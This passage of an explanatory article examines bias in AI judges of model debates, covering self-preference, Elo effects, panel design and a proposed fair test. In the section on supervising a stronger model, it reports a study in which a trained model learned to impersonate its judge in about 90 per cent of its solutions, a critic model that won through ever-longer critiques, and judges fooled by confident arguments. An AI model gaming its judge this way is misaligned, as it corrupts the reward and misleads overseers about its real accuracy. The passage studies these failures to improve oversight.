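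$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is how often the two models would choose the same option, right or wrong. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so. A positive $\kappa$ therefore means the models agree more often than their accuracy explains.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. For example, a Qwen2.5-72B judge marked 71 per cent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

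These results are also correlational, though the mechanism is easy to see, since a judge that believes a wrong answer will tend to mark it as right. But shared mistakes don't necessarily favour the judge's own debater. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both made the "eat up" mistake, so a judge built on either model might find that translation plausible whichever debater proposed it.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, shared mistakes and familiar writing were both less likely to sway the judge. The judge had not read the story, so it was unlikely to share a debater's misreading of it. Both sides also quoted the same story in short arguments, which may have made their writing more alike. By contrast, a judge of translations can form its own view of the source sentence and compare two freely written answers. These differences may explain why own-model preference did not appear in the story debates, but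 Khan and colleagues did not test this.

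## What does this mean for ranking models by debate and for supervising AI?

Own-model preference is most harmful when different models compete, because every extra vote for the judge's model raises that model's score. Research on using debate to supervise AI mostly uses self-play debates, in which both debaters are the same model, so own-model preference cannot decide the winner. A judge related to both debaters can still make other errors.

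### Ranking models

Leaderboards often convert win rates into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. If one model beats another with probability $p$, the gap between their ratings is

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Two equally good models should each win half their debates and have the same Elo rating. If the judge favours one of them by the 6.7 percentage points that Awuni and colleagues measured for models from a judge's own family, that model wins 56.7 per cent of the time and leads by about 47 Elo points.

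Replacing a neutral judge with a related one probably has a slightly smaller effect, because some of the judges that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison belonged to the opponent's family, which widened the difference. On average, judges gave their own families 55.1 per cent support, whereas an even-handed panel would have averaged 50. This 5.1-point bonus is worth about 36 Elo points. Either figure is large for a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models by automated comparisons, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 percentage points.

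*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) presented an early debate ranking that had no protection against a judge favouring its own model. Nine models debated 25 open-ended topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping sides and speaking order, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. GPT-4 judged the debates, and both it and the related model GPT-3.5 competed in them.

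Swapping sides cancels any advantage from speaking last or defending the easier position, but any preference a GPT-4 judge has for its own text would still help the GPT-4 debater in both debates. The game's symmetry therefore isn't enough to support Moniri and colleagues' claim that "the judge cannot bias the game".

GPT-4 won 167 topics against the other eight models and lost one, and a bonus of a few points could not produce that lead. But a slight lean towards GPT text could have decided closer matches, such as GPT-3.5's win over Llama-2-70b by two topics to one, with the other 22 drawn.

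The checks that Moniri and colleagues ran do not settle whether GPT-4 favoured its own model as a judge. Their ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The two rankings differed by the equivalent of three of the 36 pairs being in a different order. Three students also agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81 per cent of the time, but they read only debates between two Llama models, which contained no GPT-4 text for the judge to favour.

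Replacing GPT-4 with Llama-3-70b as judge of Llama-2-13b's matches reversed one result. Llama-2-13b lost to Mixtral by five topics to none under GPT-4 but won by eight to four under Llama-3-70b. A preference for the judge's own model family would produce this change. However, Llama-3-70b's win over Llama-2-13b was narrower when it judged the match itself (6–0) than when GPT-4 did (13–2), which is hard to attribute to own-model preference. Neither change is strong evidence, because so few topics were decided.

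### Supervising a stronger model

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight, a way for a weaker supervisor to judge the work of a more capable AI system. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so the judge can't favour one for being built on its own model, but the judge and debaters can still share mistakes. If they all hold the same false belief, the debaters might both fail to raise the objection that would expose it, and the judge is unlikely to think of it alone.

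Google DeepMind has tested this arrangement with debaters and a judge from one family. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. One copy, "Alice", solved each problem and another, "Bob", criticised the solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the remainder. The judge stayed fixed throughout training. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without a critic.

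Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent when an answer key replaced the judge, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training with an answer key. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which would matter more in practice, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

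Debate introduced its own way to fool the judge, which favoured longer critiques. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues list the similar architectures and training data of judge and debaters as a limitation. They did not test an equally capable judge from another developer, so their results cannot show whether being related to the debaters made the judge easier to fool. A related judge might have accepted Alice's solutions too readily when it saw nothing else, but in a debate it would have been just as lenient towards Bob's critiques. Some of debate's benefit could come from that balance.

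Judges tend to accept a lone answer too readily. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed. It tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same family on coding and logic problems. In three pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts and cut its rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. The study had no judge from a different family for comparison, so the excess trust could be a general weakness for confident arguments, unrelated to family.

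A judge may also favour the answer it already holds. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether parallel universes exist. They varied the models that debated and judged, and concluded that judges kept their initial stance whichever models debated. Their measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because it shows only that each judge declared a tie about equally often whichever model debated. A judge could switch sides on many questions without changing its rate of ties.

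Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the effect of judges' prior beliefs more directly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers instructed some of the model judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its starting belief. Reading the debates raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when it started with a true belief and lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when it started with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with a false belief.

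The next table shows accuracy before and after a debate. The models had no instructions about what to believe. The people started with low accuracy because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
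| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Like the DeepMind experiment, this one does not isolate family preference. Accuracy fell for Claude Sonnet 4, the only Claude judge, but both debaters were Claude models, so a preference for Claude text would have helped the true and false sides equally. The fall also narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = .068$), and Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, lost far more accuracy. The experiment does show that people gained from debates that either did not help several model judges or made them worse.

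### Choosing a fairer judge

Running every role on one model suits oversight, but it cannot be used to rank models and it gives up what a second model might know. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of small models discuss whether behaviour in a story fitted a country's etiquette, with a larger Gemma model settling disagreements. Using an answer key to pick the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have made accuracy 22.5 per cent higher on average than with a single model. The debates beat single models in 20 of 21 pairings, but only two pairings matched the larger judge working alone.

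When ranking models by debate, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than either debater. The judge may still resemble one debater more than the other, for example if it was trained on that debater's outputs. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each side's text is to the judge. A large difference would be a warning sign of bias, but not proof.

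A panel with one judge from each competing family can partly offset favouritism. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Not all of those differences reflect favouritism, because judges also differ in skill and position bias. A balanced panel can also favour one model if its judges are biased to different degrees. If one judge adds 8 points to the model from its own family and the other adds 3, their average favours the first model by 2.5 points.

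Mixed panels can also gain more from discussion. Carro and colleagues let seven judges discuss each debate after reading it. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the judges ran on different models, but fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent when all seven ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Adding more judges of the same kind did not help. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the models alone may not explain the gain.

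### Changing what the judge sees and does

Hiding names works when the names cause the bias. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debaters who revise their answers after reading one another's and then vote, with no separate judge. On a medical test with answers labelled as its own or a peer's, Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer much more often than it kept its own, a gap of 0.608. Removing the labels cut the gap to 0.024. However, the bias in this study was mostly deference to peers, not self-preference.

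Removing the debaters' names does not remove differences in their style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of these pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time. Putting both debaters' text into the same plain format would remove differences in formatting, but not in wording or reasoning.

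Swapping the order addresses only position bias, and the results also depend on how reversals are counted. Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after a swap. This raised agreement with human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, a set of everyday questions where people often see no clear winner. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, because some correct verdicts became ties. A ranking should therefore report both the final score and how often each judge changes its verdict after a swap.

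Asking judges narrower questions also helps somewhat. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested this on four strongly biased judges. Each compared two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority verdict decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 per cent, but one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, improved by 69.9 per cent and the others by much less. Simply telling judges to reason before deciding sometimes made the preference slightly worse.

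None of these changes shows whether a verdict was right. Checking that requires questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues could see that Alice was fooling the judge only because they had an answer key. Judging by the reward alone, progress looked steady. But debate is most useful where no answer key exists, and a judge that is fair on maths questions may not be fair on questions of taste.

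### A minimal fair test of two models

A fair debate between models X and Y needs three judges: one running on X, one on Y and one on Z, a model from a third family. Suppose the organisers choose 400 questions, 200 of which have a known right answer and a plausible wrong one.

1. X and Y debate each question twice, exchanging answers the second time. They write their arguments simultaneously and for a fixed number of rounds, so neither always has the last word.
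2. All three judges read the same 800 transcripts in a common plain format, without names.
3. Each judge reads every transcript twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, for a total of 4,800 verdicts.

The questions with known answers separate preference from skill. X and Y each defend the right answer in exactly half of those debates, so a judge that simply picks right answers, however often it succeeds, will give each of them 50 per cent. A score above 50 for X must come from more persuasive arguments or from a judge that favours X. The verdicts on those questions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

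| Judge | Support for X | Backs X when X is wrong | Backs Y when Y is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 61% | 36% | 14% |
| Z | 54% | 29% | 21% |
| Y | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Each of the three judges is wrong in 25 per cent of the debates, so differences in overall accuracy cannot explain the differences in support. If Z is neutral, X is the more persuasive debater and should get 54 per cent support. Judge X then adds 7 percentage points for its own model, and judge Y adds 4 for its own. The ranking would use Z's verdicts, which put X about 28 Elo points ahead. Using only judge X would have put X 78 points ahead, and using only judge Y would have ranked the models equal.

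If two judges disagree on about a fifth of the 400 debates with known answers, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 4 points. Judge X's 7-point bonus would be well outside that margin, but judge Y's 4-point bonus would be borderline. Judge Z might also resemble one of the debaters. If it resembled X, the estimate of judge X's bonus would be too low and the estimate of judge Y's too high. The two bonuses would still add up to 11 points, because their total depends only on the difference between judges X and Y. So the organisers could still tell that at least one judge was probably favouring its own model, but they would need a judge from a fourth family to check how large X's lead should be.
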